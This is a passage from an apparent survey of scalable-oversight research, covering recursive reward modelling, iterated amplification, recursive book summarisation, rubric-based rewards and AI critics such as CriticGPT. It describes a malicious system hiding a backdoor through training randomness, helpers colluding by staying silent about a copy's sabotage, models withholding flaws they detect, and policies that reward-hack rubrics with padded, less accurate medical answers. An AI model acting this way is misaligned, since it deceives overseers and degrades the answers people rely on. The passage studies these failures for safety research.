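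Leike expected human experts to write the breakdown of criteria, and thought that three to five levels would cover many tasks. Nobody had yet built the recursive part. A good test needs a task that people cannot judge directly but that existing systems can learn, and in 2019 few tasks met both conditions.

### The inductive argument

An agent is aligned, in the sense Leike and colleagues use, if it behaves as its user intends. They argue that recursive reward modelling could produce aligned agents at every level, provided that four things are true:

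- **Reward modelling works without recursion.** When a person can judge a task well, training on that person's feedback produces an aligned agent.
- **Evaluation is easier than production.** Helping to judge $A_k$'s work is a simpler task than doing it.
- **The breakdown of the evaluation is complete.** The helpers and the person between them assess everything that matters about the work.
- **Errors stay bounded.** Small mistakes by $A_{k-1}$ do not turn into steadily larger mistakes in later agents.

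The argument works like a proof by induction. $A_1$ is aligned because people can judge its task unaided. If $A_{k-1}$ is aligned, a person with its help can judge $A_k$ well enough to align it too. So $A_2$ is aligned, then $A_3$, and so on. Unlike the steps of a mathematical induction, which are exact, each agent is only approximately aligned, so the argument needs a bound on errors. Leike and colleagues present this as a research direction that may fail.

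### Whether evaluation is easier than production

Many everyday tasks fit the assumption. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that a Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Leike, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), adds that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't design.

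His most relevant evidence comes from peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four three-hour reviews take 12. When two committees judged the same papers in an experiment, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Because most submissions are rejected, two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree about 62% of the time. Agreement was much higher, at 94%, on accepting the papers rated good enough for a talk. Reviewers evidently detect something in far less time than it takes to write a paper, but two committees can also agree because they share the same prejudices.

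The assumption that evaluation is easier than generation fails for some tasks. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether an encrypted file contains one. Leike also notes that shops sell many poor nutritional supplements because buyers have no laboratory to test them in.

The exceptions that matter most for safety involve someone trying to deceive the reviewer. Leike describes a malicious system that plants a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible will approve the code. Reviewers may also be unable to run suspicious code safely, in which case writing a new program could take less effort than finding the flaw in the old one. The 2018 paper assumed only that many tasks are easier to evaluate than to do, and these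 cases show that the assumption does not hold for every task.

A helper makes the person's job easier still. Finding a bug in a long program is hard, but confirming one that a helper has pointed out usually takes little effort. A confirmed bug proves that the program is faulty, but the program may still have bugs if the helper finds none.

### What the analogy with complexity theory supports

Leike and colleagues draw a comparison with computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. Finding a round trip on a road map that visits every town exactly once can take an enormous amount of computation, but anyone can check a proposed trip by following it and ticking off the towns. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form a class called NP, and those that are quick to solve form a class called P. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems that are not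 in P, and Leike and colleagues count this as support for their assumption.

In logical notation, such a problem has the form

$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

which means that there is some $x$ for which the condition $\varphi$ holds. The agent proposes $x$ and the person checks $\varphi$. A helper adds a second quantifier:

$$\exists x\; \forall y\; \varphi(x,y)$$

This means that there is some $x$ for which $\varphi$ holds whatever $y$ is. Leike explained the formula in an online discussion below Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), a post announcing the paper. One agent proposes a plan $x$, and another names the plan's biggest weakness $y$. The person doesn't have to search for weaknesses, only to decide whether the one named is real and how serious it is, and then pass or fail the plan. The planner succeeds if the plan passes, and the critic if it fails.

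If the person can't tell whether a criticism is sound, another agent can help assess it, which adds a third quantifier. Almost every statement that interests mathematicians can be written with finitely many alternating quantifiers, so Leike and colleagues suggest that enough levels of recursion could cover a very wide range of tasks.

The round-trip example also explains an exception they concede. "Does this map have such a trip?" is a yes-or-no question, and checking a bare "yes" is as hard as answering the question yourself. But if the agent has to show the trip, checking is easy again. So evaluation may be easier than production only when the agent has to give evidence for its answer.

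The analogy does not establish that evaluation is easier for tasks such as writing novels or planning research. NP includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and exactly, and the question is whether fuzzy tasks have any similar check. People may judge a research plan wrongly, and two experts may apply different standards. The logic also assumes perfect players. Christiano, replying in the same discussion, called the analogy loose because training does not find the best possible answer at each level. Under the formula, a plan must survive every possible objection, but in practice it only has to survive those a trained critic raises.

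### How errors could accumulate

Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes grow from one level to the next. A simple recurrence shows what the answer depends on. The numbers are invented and do not describe any real system. Let $e_k$ be the share of judgements at level $k$ that are wrong:

$$e_k = a\,e_{k-1} + 0.02, \qquad e_0 = 0$$

Here 0.02 is the rate of new mistakes that people would make at each level even with perfect help, and $a$ is the extent to which the helper's mistakes carry over.

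| Carry-over $a$ | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.040 | Settles at 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.200 | Keeps growing |
| 1.2 | 0.02 | 0.073 | 0.149 | 0.519 | Keeps growing |

When $a$ is below 1, the error settles at $0.02/(1-a)$ as more levels are added. When $a$ is 1.2, more than half of the judgements at level ten are wrong.

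The value of $a$ depends on how many reports a verdict relies on and what share of the mistakes in them the person catches. Suppose a verdict on a chip requires five helper reports, and an uncaught mistake in any of them spoils it. If the person catches 90% of the mistakes, $a$ is roughly 5 × 0.1, or 0.5. If the person catches 76%, it is 5 × 0.24, or 1.2. A fairly small decline in vigilance can therefore make the recursion unstable. Leike and colleagues suggest reducing errors by using several agents whose mistakes differ, or by training agents to look for mistakes. The meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 has the same purpose.

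Errors stay tolerable in a shallow tree even with a lot of carry-over. At three levels, the low end of the range Leike mentioned, they are 3.5% and 7.3%. But the recurrence optimistically assumes that the rate of new mistakes stays at 2% as the tasks get harder, and that mistakes are spread evenly over all outputs. Since training favours overrated outputs, even a 4% error rate could leave a policy plenty of mistakes to exploit.

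### The relation to iterated amplification

A month before the DeepMind proposal, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described a closely related scheme, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In this scheme, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI model. To compare two designs for a transit system, for example, the person might ask one copy about cost, another about usefulness and another about risks, then weigh their answers. The model then learns to predict the combined answer directly. The improved model helps more with the next questions, and the cycle repeats.

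At first the model answers at random, so the person has no useful help and can answer only simple questions. The model learns those answers, and its help then lets the person answer slightly harder questions. It does not matter much how efficient the model or the team is, as long as the person working with several copies of the model does at least a little better than one copy alone.

Christiano and colleagues tested the cycle on five toy problems, with a hard-coded program in place of the person. One problem was to work out where an item ends up after the same shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. The program split the repeats in half, so that four shuffles became two shuffles followed by two more. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions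 of worked answers.

The experiment shows that such a cycle can be stable with no outside measure of success. The paper acknowledges that the experiment does not show that people can split up real problems. The experiment also gives a small example of error accumulation. The model combined with its splitting program was slightly less accurate at each depth than the model alone was one level down, because each answer depended on several others being right.

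Iterated amplification splits up the task itself, whereas recursive reward modelling splits up only the evaluation. One example in the DeepMind paper is estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. In iterated amplification, this might be split into questions about the population, the number of pineapples a person eats in a year and how long shops store them. The model learns from the answer that this reasoning produces. In recursive reward modelling, the agent can reach its estimate by any method, including one that no person would have suggested. One helper might then check the population figure and another might compare the estimate with import records. Leike and colleagues expected imitation of expert reasoning to be easier to interpret and trust, but possibly less competitive.

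This contrast applies to the version of amplification that imitates answers. Christiano and colleagues also expected that many applications would involve learning a reward function from the person and the copies, then training the model to maximise it. That is very close to recursive reward modelling, so in the discussion below Vika's post, the researcher Wei Dai asked whether DeepMind had proposed anything new. Leike was "not entirely sure". The DeepMind group had understood amplification as imitating expert reasoning, and he now found it hard to say what the term excluded.

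Christiano replied that iterated amplification covers any method that alternates between two procedures. Amplification makes an agent more capable, usually by letting several copies work on parts of a task. Distillation trains a new, efficient agent from the result. Recursive reward modelling fits this description, although he understood that its authors had developed it mostly independently. His argument for safety has the same inductive form, since the final agent is aligned if the first agent is aligned and both procedures preserve alignment. He expected at least one of the two procedures to contain almost all of the difficulty. Splitting the alignment problem into repeated steps may therefore simplify it less than it appears to.

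### Tasks that resist splitting and criteria that go missing

Some tasks may have no bottom level at which a person can judge reliably. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Leike gave the example of a book on moral philosophy. People can judge whether it is novel or interesting, but he did not know how they could tell whether it had changed their values in the right direction.

Other tasks may depend on knowledge that a model cannot explain. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* discusses a system that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body but cannot say why the drug works. A helper of similar ability could not explain it either, and a trial might miss side effects that take years to appear. Leike argues that people should reject work that lacks adequate evidence, even if it happens to be right. This keeps the judgements sound but imposes an alignment tax,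 which he thinks developers could accept for an AI that does only safety research. The 2018 paper had set a more demanding goal, that aligned agents should cost no more and perform no worse than others.

An incomplete list of criteria is dangerous even when every judgement made using it is correct. If nobody assesses whether a chip is secure, the designer may sacrifice security for speed, because training rewards speed alone. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose the list and another point out what is missing. The second agent should catch oversights, but the person cannot be sure it has found them all. They also suggest judging the list by its results in the real world. This would reveal some omissions but would also restore the incentive MONA is designed to remove.

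Wei Dai raised a different objection, that people's judgement is reliable only in familiar circumstances. A capable agent might change those circumstances, and a person could then sincerely approve of something harmful. Leike agreed that this was important but considered it outside the scope of the paper, which dealt with aligning one agent to one user. Wei Dai answered that even that problem is hard to define without saying what the agent should do when its user's judgement is unreliable.

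### Helpers that share a flaw or stay silent

The induction could also start from a bad first step. In *24*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Filan (2023) asked Leike whether people might accidentally train a helper to write criticisms that merely sound good. People working with that helper would then get better at recognising convincing criticisms, and would reward the next model for producing more of them. Each level's judgements would agree with those of the level before, but no level would be better at finding real problems.

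Leike called this one of the main questions that research on AI-assisted oversight has to settle, and proposed ways to measure it. Researchers could train a model to be deceptive and see whether the assisted judges catch it. They could also plant a flaw in a good answer, then compare how often a model can tell the flawed version from the original with how often it mentions the flaw when asked for a critique. Leike calls the difference the discriminator-critique gap. A large gap would mean that the model can detect problems that it does not report.

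Filan objected that the test assumes the planted flaws are real and do not just look like flaws to people. Leike conceded that "ground truth" was too strong a term, but argued that people can check the reason one version is worse much more easily than they can find the flaw without being told.

The same test is relevant to collusion, where a helper recognises a flaw in another model's work but doesn't report it. If a model hid malicious code in a program, a copy of that model should be able to recognise it. Leike argued that a small gap would give people more confidence that the copy would also report it. But researchers can measure the gap only on flaws they know about, so a helper that reported planted bugs but not a copy's real sabotage would pass.

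Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replied more generally that developers who can get a monitoring model to use its full ability have largely dealt with deception too. If sabotage is easier to detect than to commit, a monitor as capable as the agent should catch it. He acknowledged that a model could behave well on most tasks and wait for a rare opportunity, though it would have to spend some effort on every task deciding whether that opportunity had come. Leike assumes that detection is easier, which is least certain when an agent is actively hiding something.

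### From every task to safety research

Leike, who moved to OpenAI in 2021 and later to Anthropic, has claimed less for the method over the years. In 2018 he and his co-authors hoped to extend reward modelling to almost any task. By 2022 he wrote that recursive reward modelling "won't scale indefinitely" and only had to work well enough for people to supervise an AI that does alignment research. That AI could then look for better methods. This plan depends heavily on alignment research being easier to judge than to do. Leike argued that it must be, since otherwise researchers could not recognise a good solution even if a person found it. But researchers in the field disagree deeply about which work is worthwhile, which suggests that judging it is still hard.

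In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike reports that Anthropic's researchers spent much of 2025 on methods for helping people supervise "hard fuzzy tasks", but had made little progress on such tasks. They do not know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for do not benefit from reasoning, which would leave their methods little to improve. The result is stronger evidence about that family of methods than about recursion in particular, but recursive reward modelling was designed for this kind of task.

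He is nevertheless more optimistic about alignment than before, partly because he expects people to be able to understand the work of an AI that does research at roughly human level. They could also give it problems on which they can measure progress. This plan relies much less on having many levels of helpers. One reader replied that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models may all make the same ones. If so, adding more of those models as helpers would not provide the independent check that the bound on errors requires.

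## Splitting a task into parts that people can judge

Recursive reward modelling assumes that people can divide a hard evaluation into easier ones without losing anything important. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large test of this idea, using summaries of whole books, in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained a model to summarise short passages, then used its summaries to help people judge summaries of longer ones. Leike and Christiano, who had each proposed a recursive scheme in 2018, managed the team.

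### A tree of summaries

The model, a version of GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while the training books averaged over 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. It followed fixed rules, so neither the model nor the labellers chose how to split the task. The model then worked upwards:

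1. It summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens.
2. It summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, which left about 20 texts.
3. It summarised the results in groups of up to eight, and repeated this until a single summary covered the book.

Most books needed four levels of summaries. Later passages make little sense without earlier ones, so the model also received as many preceding summaries from the same level as would fit in its input.

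Labellers first wrote example summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the team used these comparisons for ordinary RLHF. One policy handled every level, because each task was to shorten a text.

Training began at the bottom of the tree, because people learn little from judging a summary of bad summaries. The team first trained the model to summarize the opening passages of each book, then added the task of combining those summaries. Once the model handled this "first subtree" of tasks reasonably well, the team began training it on tasks from the whole tree.

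Each summary received its own reward, and no reward passed to other nodes. If a passage summary left out a clue that mattered ten chapters later, the policy received no penalty on that passage summary for the poor book summary that resulted. As in MONA, the policy had no incentive to slant an early step to raise the score of a later one. But it also received no signal about which details the later summaries would need.

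Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one task in the tree. In the time they spent on 100,000 examples and comparisons, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books. But judging all 200 passage summaries for one book, at about four minutes each, would take as long as reading and summarising the book. The method saves time because people judge only a sample of the nodes and the model generalises to the rest.

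### Forty new books

The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summary was better. Over 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5, and over 5% scored 6, a score that OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes as similar to the average human-written summary. The model's average score was still well below the human average.

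Models trained only on the first subtree did about as well as models trained on the full tree. This is good evidence that the model generalised, since feedback on short passages and one combining step was enough for it to summarise whole books. It is also disappointing, because feedback at the higher levels, where people most need help, brought no measurable improvement. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

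Wu and colleagues could not fully explain the decline. Labels from higher levels were noisier, since labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Passage summaries also made up only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks, although they are by far the most common task when the model summarises a book. Neither fact explains why a model would get worse with more data, and the team could not rule out a bug or chance.

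### What disappears between levels

Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than summaries at any single level of the tree. Labellers had judged each training summary only against the text the model was given, so a summary could be faithful to its input but wrong about the book. In one chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine to dance. The model was given only a passage in which he asks for her hand, and it wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller comparing higher-level summaries would see the marriage proposal in the input and accept a summary that repeated it.

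Finn, the narrator of *In an Instant*, a novel in the test set, dies in a crash and watches her family as a ghost. In one model summary, Finn's friend Mo dies in the crash, then notices her mother standing alone at a later wedding. The model probably lost track of who was narrating. Labellers often reported that the model confused characters in this way, and said that the summaries read like lists of events.

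Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because a false statement may contradict another summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. If the lower summaries had also left it out, a labeller who saw only those lower summaries would have had no reason to object. Omissions also accumulate from level to level. If each level keeps an important fact 80% of the time, the fact remains after four levels only 41% of the time.

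Two further tests suggest how much information the tree of summaries loses. Wu and colleagues gave a separate model questions about books and film scripts, along with either the final summary or the summaries one level below. The model answered better with the lower-level summaries, scoring 21.0 rather than 18.5 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, though those summaries also contained more text. For another 100 questions, the team rebuilt each tree with the question included at every step. By their own count, the final text answered 29 of the questions correctly, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. Much of the loss therefore occurs because the lower-level summaries are written before it is clear which details the final one will need, and in a novel that may become clear only at the end.

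Some of these losses come from a shortcut in the experiment. In the 2018 proposal, a helper's report adds to what the judge can see, but in this experiment the lower-level summaries replaced the book. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers and the model consult the original text when a summary was unclear, so that the top-level reward measured the real task, but their models could not read enough text at once. Current models accept much longer inputs, which largely removes this obstacle. The experiment shows that recursion can make it practical to collect feedback on a task that is slow to judge. It is weaker evidence that recursion keeps the feedback accurate, and it doesn't test tasks that are beyond people's understanding, since readers can understand a novel given enough time.

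### People working on isolated pieces

The book experiment used a task that divides naturally into passages. Factored cognition is the more general hypothesis that people can solve complex problems by breaking them into self-contained pieces, each handled by someone who knows nothing about the rest. Ought, the non-profit lab that argued for judging work step by step, tested this hypothesis on people.

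In late 2018 the nonprofit Ought ran a relay in which 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming problems that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each person worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem. They started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, a one-line bug survived to the last of 41 people, since ten minutes was hardly enough to understand the code. The low success rate is weak evidence of how well a practised team could do, because many of the other problems had only a few turns and no matched group worked alone for comparison.

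Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did, similar to the minimum rule for process reward models, which scores a solution by its worst step.

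Judges who saw only the main claim classified 55% of claims correctly, which is about chance. Accuracy rose to 65% with one layer of evidence and 69% with two. At two layers, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and one of 25 false ones. But Ought chose the cut-offs for each depth after seeing the results, and two other reasonable choices gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought did not claim that two layers were better than one.

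Judges accepted most of the false claims that passed because they overlooked missing evidence. For example, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations calling the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that they were immature adults. The opposing expert had read all of it but could reply only with short quotations, none of which was enough to correct the impression. Ought proposed letting this expert explain the problem in their own words, which is similar to a written critique.

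The experiments described in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) showed that splitting up a judgment works in some cases but fails when the important evidence is spread thinly across a text. Wei Dai commented on the post that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later ones.

### Checklists as rewards

A newer way to split an evaluation is to write a rubric, which lists the qualities of a good answer, and have a judge model check the answer against it. Unlike Ought's judges, the judge model sees the whole answer. Developers mainly use rubrics as rewards in open-ended areas such as medical advice, where no answer key exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, also describes mathematical rubrics that penalise spurious steps in solutions with correct answers.

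Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. If $c_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the weight, the reward is

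$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (the formula and the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 500 units fails the safe-dose criterion, but if it meets all the others, it still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A one-line answer that gives only the correct dose scores at most 0.36, even if the judge also credits it with avoiding the pitfall.

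In another version, the judge reads all the criteria and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This usually worked better, and Gunjal and colleagues used it for the rubric rows below. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
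| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a rubric raised the score by about as much as adding a reference answer, and using both worked best. HealthBench grades answers against rubrics written by physicians, so it may favour models trained with rubrics. But training with rubrics also beat training with the plain judge on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, by up to 7% in relative terms.

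The score was 37.2% with or without the pitfall criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to predict another model's mistakes. That is a worrying weakness in a reward, because training will produce mistakes that nobody listed.

### Exploiting what the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained policies on medical and science questions and had a panel of three stronger models recheck the judge's decisions. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria it newly credited to the policy early in training, and 65% by the end. The most common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. With a stronger judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and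 21%.

Using a stronger judge did not fix the gaps. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the policy trained with the stronger judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

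The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. During training, the policy met more of the criteria for including things (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the others. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational.

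*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a more direct test. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Recommending a needless, risky test did not lower the reward, because no criterion covered that mistake. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points.

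A policy trained on this reward answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, including that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. Across the benchmark, its score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Language models did the scoring, but two judge models from different families also preferred the untrained model's answers when they were given no rubric.

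### Stopping easy points from offsetting a serious failure

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes most of the problem to adding up points across criteria, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy points. The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the bicarbonate example, if one group contained the safe dose, the reason for a partial correction and the overcorrection pitfall, the answer that recommends 500 units would lose all 2.6 points for that group, and its score would fall from 0.81 to 0.51.

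| Training reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 26.0 |
| Sum of criteria, shorter answers | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the loss with no change to the wording, while limiting the length of answers barely helped. ProRubric also rewrites each group's description and adds a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. With that condition, the needless test lowers the score by 5.8 points. But the groups' scores are still added together, so extra material is still rewarded, and the policy remains far below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria. The damage also depends on the subject. In creative and other writing tasks, ordinary rubric training raised the equivalent score by 16 points,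 and the researchers could not establish why.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the policy cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. This method can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. The study's main measure of hacking is the gap between the training judge's score and a stronger judge's, which can't reveal a missing criterion because both judges score answers against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair defects in the rubric before reinforcement learning begins.

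## Models that point out flaws to human judges

A critique describes the flaws in one particular answer, so it can cover problems that the writer of a rubric did not foresee. Recursive reward modelling depends on people judging better with a model's critiques or other help than without it. Ideally, they should also judge better than the model would alone. Otherwise, developers could get more accurate labels by using the model as the judge, but then nobody would be checking the model.

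### Finding more flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques of summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one story, the narrator admires a quiet king who does every job himself and turns out to be Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. One summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the game.

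Labellers wrote critiques of the model's summaries, and the team trained the model to write similar critiques. They also trained the same model to write the summaries, to predict whether a summary had a flaw, and to predict whether a person would find a critique helpful. Because one model did all these tasks, any information it had about mistakes when summarising should also have been available to it when writing critiques.

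The researchers then asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. Labellers who saw critiques found about 50% more flaws in about the same time. On the model's own summaries, they found a flaw 78% of the time, compared with 54% without help, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labellers with help also found more of the serious ones.

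People who see eight criticisms may accept some bad ones, so listing more flaws does not prove that they judge better. To check this, the team included summaries that labellers had written to be misleading, and each writer recorded the flaw they had hidden. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The writers judged 71% of the critiques from assisted readers to be valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted readers. The help therefore led readers to more real flaws without noticeably increasing the share of false ones, though assisted readers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws.

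RLHF usually needs a different judgment, which is whether one answer is better than another. Saunders and colleagues had first tested whether critiques help with this, treating the combined verdict of five unassisted people as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made a single judge significantly more accurate, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. The team dropped this test because it needed too much labelling.

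### Training a critic on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review Python code written by ChatGPT. Instead of imitating human critiques, it learned by RLHF. That required people to say which critique of a program was better, which is difficult if they don't know what is wrong with the program. The researchers therefore had contractors plant the bugs:

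1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to ChatGPT's code and describes it. They also check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractor ranks four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description of the bug.
3. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the critic trains on its scores.

Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a known bug to refer to. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

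In one example, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only from the directory "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with that text. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could get past the check by giving another directory a similar name, such as "/safedir2". In the same review, it criticized the function for opening files only for reading, one of several points whose importance it exaggerated.

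CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they sometimes didn't know a particular software library. CriticGPT also had an advantage because it had trained on bugs of the same kind. A fairer test used mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and that a contractor had already caught. In that test, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

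### Missed bugs and false alarms

A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs, but it also invents more problems. CriticGPT's final version controls this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ sets how much length counts. Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.5, and another has five comments and a score of 0.9. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the short critique wins by 1.7 to 1.4, and at $\lambda = 0.3$ the long one wins by 2.4 to 2.1.

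People working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The resulting critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and much more complete than those people wrote alone. They contained fewer invented problems and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than those people wrote alone. For a given level of completeness, these human-model teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone could at any setting of $\lambda$. People therefore contributed mainly by removing false alarms. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms would be best for RLHF.

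They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a labeller had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference arises because CriticGPT selected the answers in the first group. That selection is useful, but it does not show that critiques helped people judge any given answer more accurately.

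A more direct test was less encouraging. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not make them significantly more accurate. Leike, who managed the team, later called the result a "resounding 'maybe'", because average accuracy was higher with the critic but the difference could have been noise. He considers this the real test, since critiques are meant to make judgments more accurate. The test may have been unusually hard for the critic, because the researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find suitable pairs of solutions, while the critic had only one attempt at each.

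Both OpenAI studies therefore found that help reveals more flaws, but neither clearly showed that it helps people choose the better of two answers.

### Flaws that a critic leaves out

Saunders and colleagues also measured the discriminator-critique gap, the difference between the flaws a model can detect and those it reports. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. In the first, they kept the summary that the model's flaw detector scored better. In the second, the model critiqued each summary, a person judged how serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious critique. The detector chose better summaries, which suggests the model had information about quality that its critiques left out.

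Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had subtler flaws. But the detector's lead over the critiques did not shrink as models grew. On artificial tasks, the detector did better on a type of logic puzzle, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

Some of this unreported information may not be a flaw that anyone could explain. For example, Saunders and colleagues suggest that a detector might recognise the style of a labeller whose answers are often poor. Detectors can also miss flaws that critics find. McAleese and colleagues trained models to detect whether someone had planted a bug in a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. McAleese and colleagues concluded that training a detector was not enough to reveal all the information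 a model has. A small gap between a detector and a critic is therefore weak evidence that the critic is reporting everything it could.

### When people defer to the model

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a chatbot answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and proposed a less encouraging explanation. A person can beat the model without checking any of its claims, by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answers to the rest. If someone knows 30% of the answers and the model is right on 75% of the others, this strategy scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 82.5%. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

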